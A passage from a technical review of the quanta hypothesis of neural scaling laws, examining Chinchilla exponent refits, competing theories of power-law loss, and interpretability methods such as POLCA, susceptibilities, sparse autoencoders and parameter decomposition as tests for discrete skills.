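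### The link between parameters and data

Researchers can test the predicted relation between the parameter exponent, a, and the data exponent, a/(a+1), without finding any quanta. The data exponent should be smaller, because each further quantum is rarer than the last and takes more data to learn.

The best-known measurements come from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models on up to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the formula

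L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss. They reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The quanta hypothesis predicts β = 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, while some other theories predict that the exponents are equal. The measured value was slightly closer to the quanta prediction, as Michaud and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

That fit was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula. The new exponents were 0.35 and 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. The new fit also agreed with two other methods from the original study, which the old fit had contradicted.

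Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) also refitted Chinchilla data in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* and obtained even higher data exponents. The table shows two of their fits, one by ordinary least squares and one by a method that gives less weight to outliers.

| Fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent predicted from quanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
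| Refit, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Refit, 2026, least squares | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Refit, 2026, less weight on outliers | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The evidence has moved against the prediction. In the 2024 refit of Chinchilla, the data exponent is about five standard errors above the predicted value and within one standard error of being equal to the parameter exponent. The pattern extends beyond Chinchilla. Czech and colleagues collected the ratio of the data exponent to the parameter exponent from many studies. Of the eleven ratios for models of web text, seven are above 1, which contradicts the prediction for any value of a. The other four are between 0.82 and 0.97, and could fit the prediction if the parameter exponent were small enough.

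The formula may be part of the problem. It adds a loss from having too few parameters to a loss from having too little data, whereas in the quanta model parameters and data both limit the number of quanta learned. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint law from this idea, in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data is available. *Skaling* (2026) tests another law that couples parameters and data. On one large collection of training runs, its error was about two thirds lower than the Chinchilla formula's when extrapolating to other model sizes, and more than half lower when extrapolating to other amounts of data. This supports some form of coupling between parameters and data, but not the quanta model in particular. A fairer test of the predicted relation would be to fit the joint quanta law to the Chinchilla runs and check whether it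 predicts held-out losses as well as competing laws do.

### If skills arrive one after another

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, reply that the failed prediction depends on how training works, not on whether skills are discrete. If the optimizer makes the network learn skills one after another, each in the same number of steps, as in their simplified model, then loss scales with training steps by the same exponent as with parameters. Language models usually train on each piece of text only once, so more steps also mean more data, and the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula should then be equal. They note that this agrees better with the 2024 refit, but they don't claim that it fully describes how models scale.

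The reply is reasonable, since Adam speeds up the learning of rare skills in small networks. But it can hold only over a limited range. If every skill takes the same number of steps, the model has to learn rarer skills from fewer examples. With a = 0.35, the model would have seen about 11 times fewer examples of a skill 1,000 times further down the list by the time it learned that skill. Eventually there would be too few examples to learn from, and the data exponent would fall back towards a/(a+1).

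The reply also makes the relation harder to test, because a parameter exponent of 0.35 now allows a data exponent anywhere from 0.26 to 0.35, depending on the optimizer. The 2026 refits give exponents above this range, but they differ so much from the 2024 refit that the fitting method clearly matters. In Pythia, the exponents for training steps were too low even for the original prediction, so sequential learning can't explain both departures.

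### Power laws without discrete skills

Even a perfect match between the exponents would not show that skills are discrete if other mechanisms produce the same power laws. The hypothesis also has to explain why skill frequencies should follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues suggest that this could result from the way skills build on one another. If each further level of prerequisites multiplies the total number of quanta by 10 and divides their typical frequency by 12, frequency falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The result is a power law only if the two rates keep the same relation from level to level, which they assume and nobody has measured in a language model.

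Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the data does. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Every step between linked points is equally common. If a model either knew a step or didn't, like Hutter's memoriser, its error would fall exponentially as the data grew. But a power law fitted the losses better than an exponential, with a squared error about 24 times smaller. This is plausibly because the model has to estimate probabilities, which it can do gradually. Estimating them by counting steps gives a reducible loss that falls as 1/D, without any skill being learned all at once.

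The exponents in this experiment were about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, far higher than in most studies of language. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore also trained models on web text and on text from progressively simpler language models. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. This fits poorly with the quanta hypothesis, which implies that the two exponents should change together, both under its original relation and under sequential learning, where they are equal.

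Another explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies this in a toy model. With little overlap, the loss is roughly the total frequency of the features the model leaves out, as in the quanta model. With strong overlap, every feature is present but interferes with the others. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, and the loss also falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, without any feature having to switch from absent to present.

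The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the loss of open language models falls as a power of their width (the number of dimensions), with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the exponent for parameters is about 0.30. This is close to the Chinchilla value, but a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism, as the review notes.

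A third theory predicts the data exponent from the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurable properties. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−r), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its floor as n^(−g). In a sample of D tokens, chance correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its reducible loss falls as

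D^(−g/(2r))

The predicted exponent is 0.185 for the children's stories in TinyStories (g = 0.325, r = 0.88) and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues measured in trained models agreed with both predictions within the margin of error. They estimated g from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly is impractical, but they did not fit any parameter to the scaling curve. The quanta hypothesis has no comparable success on natural text, because its exponent a comes from the loss curve it is meant to explain. However, the test covers contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory does not predict how loss scales with the number of parameters.

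None of these results rules out discrete skills. A model could extend the context it uses by learning many separate skills, and superposition could coexist with abrupt learning. But the theories make different, testable predictions. If the original quanta relation holds, the data exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues imply parameter exponents of 0.23 for the stories and 0.16 for Wikipedia. Researchers could also make some skills rarer in the training text without changing the skills themselves. The quanta hypothesis predicts that the scaling exponent would then change with the frequencies, while under strong superposition it should stay nearly the same unless the frequencies become very uneven.

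## Splitting one token's loss into several breakthroughs

QDG, and the frequency test based on it, assign each token to a single skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, dropped this assumption. Their method splits the loss on each token into a few dozen curves, each for one direction in which the weights can move. Suppose a polygenic token depends on three skills, and the model learns each by moving its weights in a different direction. Three of the curves should then drop sharply, even if the token's ordinary loss falls smoothly. If such a drop comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened out, they call it a hidden breakthrough.

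### Choosing the directions

Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) first looks for directions along which the loss curves strongly. The Hessian is a square table of the rates at which each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. A small movement along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

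Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, use an example with only two weights:

L(x, y) = ½ (1000x² + y²)

The slope is 1000x in the x direction and y in the y direction, so the eigenvectors point along the two axes, with eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1. The loss is shaped like a long valley with steep sides, and the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, points across it.

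Kangaslahti and colleagues compute the top eigenvector at a series of checkpoints, first removing the directions they already have so that each new one is at right angles to the earlier ones. They expected these directions to capture most of the movement during training because *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) had reported that gradients soon come to lie mostly along a few top eigenvectors, which change only slowly.

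### Dividing up the loss

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, had already divided changes in a network's loss among its individual weights. They found that barely more than half of the weights help to lower the loss in any one training step. POLCA divides the change among the chosen directions instead, and does so separately for each token. If θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t and b is a direction of length 1, the change in the loss on token x due to movement along b is approximately

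[b · ∇L(x; θₜ)] × [b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)]

The first bracket is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. POLCA adds an estimated correction for curvature. The running total of these changes is the token's projected loss along b, which starts at zero and falls whenever movement along b improves the prediction.

As an invented example, suppose there are two directions and the weights move 0.5 units along both between every pair of checkpoints. At checkpoint 1, the token's loss has a slope of −1.6 bits per unit along direction 1 and zero along direction 2. By checkpoint 2 the loss has therefore fallen by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 bits, all of it due to direction 1. The whole run might look like this:

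| Checkpoint | Projected loss, direction 1 | Projected loss, direction 2 | Loss on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

Each projected loss does most of its falling in two intervals, but the loss itself declines steadily over four.

The last step is to group tokens with similar curves, separately for each direction. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of curves and leaves out the rest. A token can be in one group for direction 1 and a different group for direction 2, which QDG does not allow. Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard every direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises, which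 are about half of the tokens.

### Finding carries in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on addition, where the skills are known. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, using 64 sums at each of 10,000 steps. They tracked its loss on the 5,000 answer digits of 1,250 other sums and computed a new direction every 200 steps, 50 in all. They labelled each digit with its place and whether it receives a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit receives a carry from 7 + 6 and the thousands digit receives one from 9 + 5, while the ones and hundreds digits receive none.

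Clustering the ordinary loss curves produced two groups that largely reflected the digits' places, not whether the digits received a carry. At most 51 percent of the digits in either group received one. That is close to chance, since random digits produce a carry into the tens place 45 percent of the time and into the hundreds place just under half the time.

Clustering the projected losses recovered both skills. One group along the first direction consisted almost entirely of thousands digits. In one group along the second direction, 90 percent of the digits received a carry. The best group from any direction was 97 percent carries and contained 74 percent of the carries that HDBSCAN assigned to a group. The table compares this result with alternatives, including POLCA with randomly chosen directions.

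| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes due to 50 large single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints in random order | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss favors POLCA, because POLCA's score is the best from dozens of directions, while ordinary loss has only two groups to choose from. Kangaslahti and colleagues also reached the 97 percent score by using the right answers to choose the clustering settings and type of direction that worked best on this task.

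Random directions are a fairer comparison, and they find carries nearly as well, although their best group contains somewhat fewer carries (66 percent). Most of the improvement over ordinary loss therefore doesn't depend on the Hessian. A likely reason is that tokens with similar gradients have similar slopes along any direction, so even a random direction captures some of the similarity that QDG measures at a single checkpoint.

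### Groups of tokens in English

A 2024 workshop version, *Loss in the Crowd*, covered only arithmetic. For the later version, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 other tokens through 14,000 training steps, saving a checkpoint every 200 steps.

Clustering the ordinary losses again gave two groups, one of padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length) and one of later pieces of nouns that span several tokens, such as the end of "Silesian". POLCA found groups that this clustering had missed, including commas that close a parenthetical phrase, the word "of", and parts of foreign names. Along one direction, appositive phrases such as "a type of diacritic" (after "a diaeresis") formed one group, and similar phrases that are not appositives, such as items in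 a list, formed another. When the projected loss of one group rose, the other's fell.

Such mirror images follow from the formula, because the distance the weights move along b is the same for all tokens. When the weights move quickly along b, the projected loss of every token with a slope in that direction rises or falls at the same moment. Simultaneous drops along one direction are therefore weak evidence that the tokens share a skill, since a single movement could affect several unrelated mechanisms.

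The average projected loss fell along 26 of the 30 directions, and 22 of those had at least one group with a simple description. A description was simple if it needed no more than two parts of speech to cover 70 percent of the group, looking only at the token and the three before it. Kangaslahti and colleagues then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten most central examples. The 22 out of 26 result is hard to judge without knowing how often groups formed from the text alone would pass the same test. The number of groups also can't serve as a count of skills, because a group of repeated newlines appears along three of the six directions for which the paper shows examples.

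The projected losses also fall by only roughly 0.1 to 1 along the directions shown, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens starts at around 10. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report how much of each token's total improvement the 26 directions explain, so most of the learning may be happening outside those directions.

### Whether learning happens in these directions

Song and colleagues tested directly whether networks learn along the top eigenvectors. They trained small image and text classifiers until the gradient lay almost entirely along these directions, then restricted each update to those directions. The training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the top directions from each update, training worked as well as before, even though this discarded most of the gradient. Updates restricted to the top directions also failed to lower the loss with Adam.

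The valley example shows how this can happen. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost straight across the valley. Yet 0.125 of the remaining loss of 0.175 comes from y, and the network can remove that part only by moving along the valley floor. Randomly chosen training examples keep moving the weights slightly up the steep sides, and the gradient mostly pushes them back. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise argues that the top directions affect how the curvature changes during training but don't account for most of the fall in loss.

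Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect oscillation, so they collect many directions and drop those along which the average projected loss rises. But this filter could miss oscillation. Suppose x moves from 0.01 to −0.01, which leaves the loss unchanged. The formula above gives a change of 10 × (−0.02) = −0.2. When x moves back, the formula gives −10 × 0.02 = −0.2. Weights that only bounce across the valley would thus seem to make steady progress, and the filter would keep that direction.

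The exact correction for curvature, ½ × 1000 × 0.02² = 0.2, cancels this error. POLCA has to estimate the correction for each token, and Kangaslahti and colleagues report that including it barely changes the curves. Either the weights bounced very little between checkpoints or the estimates were too small. The chart for the second direction in the arithmetic experiment suggests a problem, because its scale of projected loss runs down to −4, while a model that guesses among ten digits has a loss of only 2.3 nats. Other directions must have raised the loss on those digits, or the projected losses are too large.

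### Whether the drops are abrupt

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that learning typically involves a series of breakthroughs at various scales. They think a breakthrough suggests a discrete category, where "the model either knows the concept or doesn't know it". This is close to the first assumption of the quanta hypothesis, so it matters how they identify a breakthrough.

They use a formula from Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. The breakthrough in a curve f is the time t at which

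[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, with Δ set to 100 steps in the arithmetic experiment. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average of these times across its tokens is later than step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has levelled off.

Every curve has a point where this quantity is largest, so the formula gives a date whether or not there was a breakthrough. If a token's projected loss fell in a straight line with a little noise, the noise alone would determine the date. For a group of such tokens, with equally strong noise throughout the 10,000 steps, the average date would be around step 5,000, and the group would count as having a hidden breakthrough. Ordinary loss curves score zero on this measure because their steep early fall outweighs anything later.

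The formula also has the wrong sign for a falling curve. Chen and colleagues used it mainly on scores that rise, where it marks the start of the rise. For a loss that goes 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, it gives −2 just before the drop and +2 just after, so the formula as printed marks the end of the drop. A drop that began before step 1,000 and levelled off after it could therefore count as hidden.

The random directions are the closest control for abruptness. Only 3.1 percent of their groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 35.5 percent for POLCA, so the late breakthrough dates are not just noise that affects all directions equally. But about nine tenths of the POLCA directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, and the method selects directions with high curvature, along which the weights oscillate most, so one would expect late activity along them even if every skill improved gradually.

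The choice of directions can determine whether a breakthrough appears. In the two-direction example, the weights always move equally far along both directions, so they travel along the diagonal between them. If the method had used that diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it, the diagonal would account for the entire smooth fall from 5 bits to 1 and the other curve would stay at zero, so the method would find no hidden breakthroughs in the same training run. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question, and note that an eigenvector could mix several concepts.

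A convincing control would apply the whole procedure, including the choice of directions and the filters, to a model that is known to learn gradually, such as one that only has to estimate word frequencies. If it found as many hidden breakthroughs there, finding them would not be evidence of discrete skills. Another useful check would be to compare how long each drop lasts with how long the average loss takes to fall, as Minniti and colleagues did for their parity tasks. This comparison would be easy for the carries, but Kangaslahti and colleagues report neither a duration nor a gradual control, and they report only one run of each model. Saphra's own warning about noisy loss curves also applies, because POLCA multiplies the number of curves to search by up to 50.

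Other studies of sudden changes have run some of these checks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) compared the number of correct words in a model's output with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events would produce. In all five seeds, this measure and several others changed together around steps 230 to 250. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a phase transition, which is that some measure tied to the mechanism should change more sharply as the network, the data or the computing power grows.

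Chen and colleagues went further by intervening in training. They studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and found that attention heads focusing on grammatically related words formed within a brief window in all three seeds. Scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. When they penalised this kind of attention throughout training, the rise did not occur. A similar experiment with POLCA would stop the weights from moving along the direction associated with carrying, then check whether the model still learned the rest of addition but not carrying.

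Even a sharp, repeatable drop in projected loss would not show that the skill formed suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) found that models learn intermediate steps of a computation before the loss falls at all, and that disabling individual steps damages performance later. POLCA would probably miss this stage, because the loss has almost no slope along a direction that does not yet improve any prediction.

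## Grouping tokens by other internal measurements

If QDG's groups correspond to real units inside a model, other ways of measuring the model should find the same units. Researchers have since grouped tokens by how attention heads respond to changes in the data, split activations into sparse features, and split the weights into parts.

### How a head responds to one token

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it measures how a material responds to a weak outside field. In their version, the field is a change to the data that makes one token in one context count slightly more. The response is, roughly, a change in how tightly the data constrain the weights of one attention head.

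Retraining the model for every token would be far too expensive, but the response equals a covariance that one can estimate without changing the data. Baker and colleagues make many small random changes to one head's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. For each change, they record the average loss L and the loss ℓ on the token in question. Then

susceptibility = −Cov(L, ℓ − L)

Suppose three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 nats. If they raise the loss on token A by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its susceptibility is −0.0006. If they lower the loss on token B by the same amounts, its susceptibility is +0.0007. The changes make A harder to predict and B easier, so the head normally helps the model predict A and hinders it in predicting B. Repeating this for every head gives each token a list of susceptibilities, and tokens with similar lists presumably depend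 on the heads in similar ways.

Baker and colleagues tried this on a model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, looking for patterns in how the heads' susceptibilities vary together across tokens. The strongest pattern, in which all heads respond alike, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in one layer and 99 percent in the other. In all four seeds, the next strongest pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit, which copies from earlier in the text, from the rest. Earlier studies had identified the same heads by other means, so the method can recover a known mechanism. But this second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent of the variation in the two layers, so it would have been hard to recognise as important without knowing which heads to expect.

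Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same model through training and found that tokens that continue a repeated sequence separated from the others. They also noticed a group they had not been looking for, spaces that follow other spaces. These were arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them, from a few to hundreds. This suggests that the model keeps some sort of running count, which varies by degree. The overall layout was similar across the four seeds, although different heads served the same functions in different seeds.

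### The clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and computed 32 susceptibilities for every token. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance. Conductance is the share of a group's link weight that leads outside the group, and it is about 1 for a random set of tokens.

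The search for low conductance starts from a random token, finds the best-separated cluster around it, and rejects the cluster if it is tiny or includes nearly every token within reach. Unlike QDG, it doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance or force every token into a cluster. It found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens, so at least a third of the tokens belong to no cluster. A language model labeled the clusters and the researchers checked the labels. They also read a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that a single theme described more than 90 percent of the tokens in most of them.

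Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The opening bracket in f(x) is separate from the one in a multiple-choice option such as (a), and "00" in a time of day is separate from "00" in hexadecimal code. Other clusters group different tokens. One contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

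These examples show that the clusters don't depend only on the correct answer. But the few tokens before each example would also distinguish most of these uses, so the clusters, like QDG's groups, may only reflect similarities in the text. The tokens within most clusters are also fairly uniform. Their average entropy per cluster is 1.23, about the same as for two or three equally common tokens.

Gordon and colleagues ran a different control, repeating the analysis with purely random changes to the weights instead of changes that favoured low loss. This gave 288 smaller, less varied clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore contains information that random damage to the heads does not reveal. The control does not show how much of the grouping reflects the text.

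They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. For 259 of the 510 clusters, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80 percent of the tokens sampled from the cluster. Nearly all of these features were active on less than 5 percent of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. This is a lenient test, because most of those other clusters contain different tokens. A feature that responds to every opening bracket could pass as a match for a cluster of brackets after function names. But the autoencoders came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which could have made matches harder to find.

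The clusters kept some of their coherence in five larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. When Gordon and colleagues used a larger model's susceptibilities to rebuild the network of links, the original clusters still had conductances well below 1. This fits the assumption that larger models keep the skills of smaller ones. The same result would also follow if all the models reflected the same patterns in the text.

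However, the larger models gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although the hypothesis says that they have more quanta. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the measurements are noisier in larger models and that these models respond to more patterns, which blurs the boundaries between groups. Both explanations are plausible, but either would mean that the number of clusters is not the number of skills. Cluster sizes can't be used to test the predicted frequencies either, because the sample contained equal shares of mathematics problems, e-mails and general web text.

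Agreement between this method and QDG is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods, since both measure how the loss on a token responds to small changes in the weights. A proper comparison would run both methods on the same tokens in the same model and measure how often they group the same pairs of tokens together.

### Sparse features as candidate quanta

Sparse autoencoders use activations instead of losses, so they are a more independent source of evidence. The encoder turns a vector of activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder multiplies each number by its own fixed direction and adds up the results. Training penalises error in reproducing the original vector and the use of many nonzero numbers. Each entry in the list is called a latent or feature, and people can often tell what it represents from the text on which it is active.

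These features look rather like quanta. Each is either active or inactive on a given token, several can be active at once, and some are needed far more often than others. Larger autoencoders also find rarer features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Templeton and colleagues that a large autoencoder had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

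In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) showed that an autoencoder's error can follow a scaling law of the same form as the one for quanta. Suppose a model's activations contain discrete features, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(a+1)), and an autoencoder needs one latent for each feature. The best use of N latents is to cover the N most common features. The remaining error then falls as N^(−a), by the same sum that gives the scaling law for quanta.

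Here, though, the autoencoder grows while the language model stays the same. Larger autoencoders find rarer features, which is evidence about the order in which a dictionary gains them. It doesn't show that the language model learned those features in that order, or learned any of them suddenly.

### Features that split and combine

A larger autoencoder often replaces a feature that a smaller one found with several narrower features, which is called feature splitting. In one well-known case, a single feature for base64 text became three in a larger autoencoder, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If features were indivisible units, the larger autoencoder should keep the smaller one's features and add new ones.

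Leask and colleagues tested how common such changes are by moving features between autoencoders of different sizes, with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller one had lacked that information. In other cases the reconstruction got worse because the new feature duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had. Those features had to replace old ones, and some resembled several old features.

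The penalty on active features can explain why. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for every combination and needs only one at a time, so the penalty favours it. But the model may have only six features, in which case the "blue square" latent is a product of the autoencoder's training.

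To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that larger autoencoders are unlikely to yield one complete list of indivisible units.

This weakens the case for treating features as quanta more than it weakens the hypothesis itself, because a model could have a fixed list of quanta even if this tool divides them badly. But the list of features a researcher gets depends on the size of the dictionary, much as the number of QDG groups depends on a setting, so neither method provides the independent count that the hypothesis requires.

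### Counting characters on a curve

Continuous features pose a more serious difficulty. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no separate parts. The autoencoders covered the circle with latents, each active on one arc, and kept improving slightly as the number of latents grew into the dozens. Someone who saw only the latents could have concluded that the data contained dozens of discrete features.

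If this happens in language models, common curved features could use up most of a large autoencoder's latents. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because nearly all the other latents went to a single common curve. The error still followed a power law, but the exponent came from how finely the latents covered the curve. Michaud and colleagues left open whether real autoencoders behave this way. When their artificial curved features also varied in strength, as real ones may, a few latents were enough and adding more barely helped.

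At least one skill that QDG picked out does involve such a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model gets no direct information about how wide its tokens are, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

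The researchers began with sparse features and found ten that track the character count. For example, one is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65. When they averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of its variation. The ten features lie at intervals along the curve, and blending the two or three nearest features gives a good approximation of the points in between. The features are a convenient way to describe positions on the curve.

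Interventions showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In one text, the next word, "aluminum", did not fit on the line. Replacing the activations for the true count of 42 characters with those for other counts changed how strongly the model predicted a line break.

The rest of the calculation also has many parts. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for line width just before the line is full. A single one of these heads would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several that are sensitive to different distances. It then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts. The count itself also comes from many heads, with five in the first layer accounting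 for 93 percent of its variation and 11 across the first two layers accounting for 97 percent.

A mechanism like this can improve gradually, with no point at which the model goes from lacking the skill to having it. Suppose a model estimates that 8 characters remain on the line and the next word needs 10. If the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 characters, it should give a line break a probability of about 66 percent. The probability rises to 84 percent with a standard deviation of 2 characters and to 98 percent with a standard deviation of 1. The loss on a correct line break falls correspondingly from 0.61 bits to 0.25 and then to 0.03.

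The finding by Gurnee and colleagues makes it difficult to call this skill indivisible, because its parts have uses of their own and a model could have a rough version of any of them. But they studied a finished model, so their results don't rule out that the quantum is the whole mechanism and that its parts come together quickly during training. Their model is also much larger than the Pythia model in which QDG found its group of line breaks, and the smaller model may use a cruder method.

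### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition comes closest to looking for quanta as Michaud and colleagues originally described them, as modules that carry out a computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat a network's weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, one of these vectors should hold this fact, even if it involves weights in several layers. Removing that vector should affect the model's output only on inputs that need the fact.

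Their method trains the parts to add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few parts as possible. In three toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors. Unlike QDG, it at least offers a criterion for what counts as one unit. It also allows several units to contribute to a single prediction, as polygenic tokens require.

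Later versions have been applied to small language models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model of induction and found parts related to golf and basketball in GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each read one direction in the activations and write to one other. For each input, they looked for the combination of supposedly unneeded matrices whose removal would do the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand that removal.

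This condition also discourages feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition split one general mechanism for closing brackets into two pieces that do the same thing, one assigned to round brackets and the other to square ones. On a round bracket, the piece for square brackets would count as unneeded, so the output should be the same with or without it, but leaving it in would double the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than with methods based on activations. They also found that pieces of the attention layers usually span several heads, which suggests that a head is not a natural unit either. They changed how the model predicts emotions by editing the pieces by hand.

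It is unclear whether these pieces are quanta. Each is simple because the method allows only simple matrices, so a larger mechanism would have to combine several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues introduce a way to group them but rarely use it in their analyses. They also assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and acknowledge that one has to accept that such mechanisms exist in real networks. A successful decomposition supports modularity, but to connect it with the quanta hypothesis, researchers would have to measure how often each mechanism is needed and how quickly it formed.

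### Following features through training

Features are hard to follow across checkpoints because separately trained autoencoders learn partly different features and number them differently. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Each feature keeps the same index throughout, but its direction and strength can change. The strength of a feature that appears during training therefore starts near zero and grows.

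Ge and colleagues developed a version of this for activations. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted it to the weights of the readout, the table of output vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. They used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They sorted the features by how their strength changed during training. Some emerged late, some persisted, and others faded after an early peak. Units that fade don't fit an account in which quanta are only ever added, though these features describe groups of words in one table and needn't correspond to skills.

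In Pythia, the readout changed most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600. In the same period, broad categories such as words for animals became recognisable from its weights. Many features changed together, so a burst of change at this stage is not a sign that the model has just learned one particular skill. Pythia also has too few public checkpoints in this period to show how abrupt the change was.

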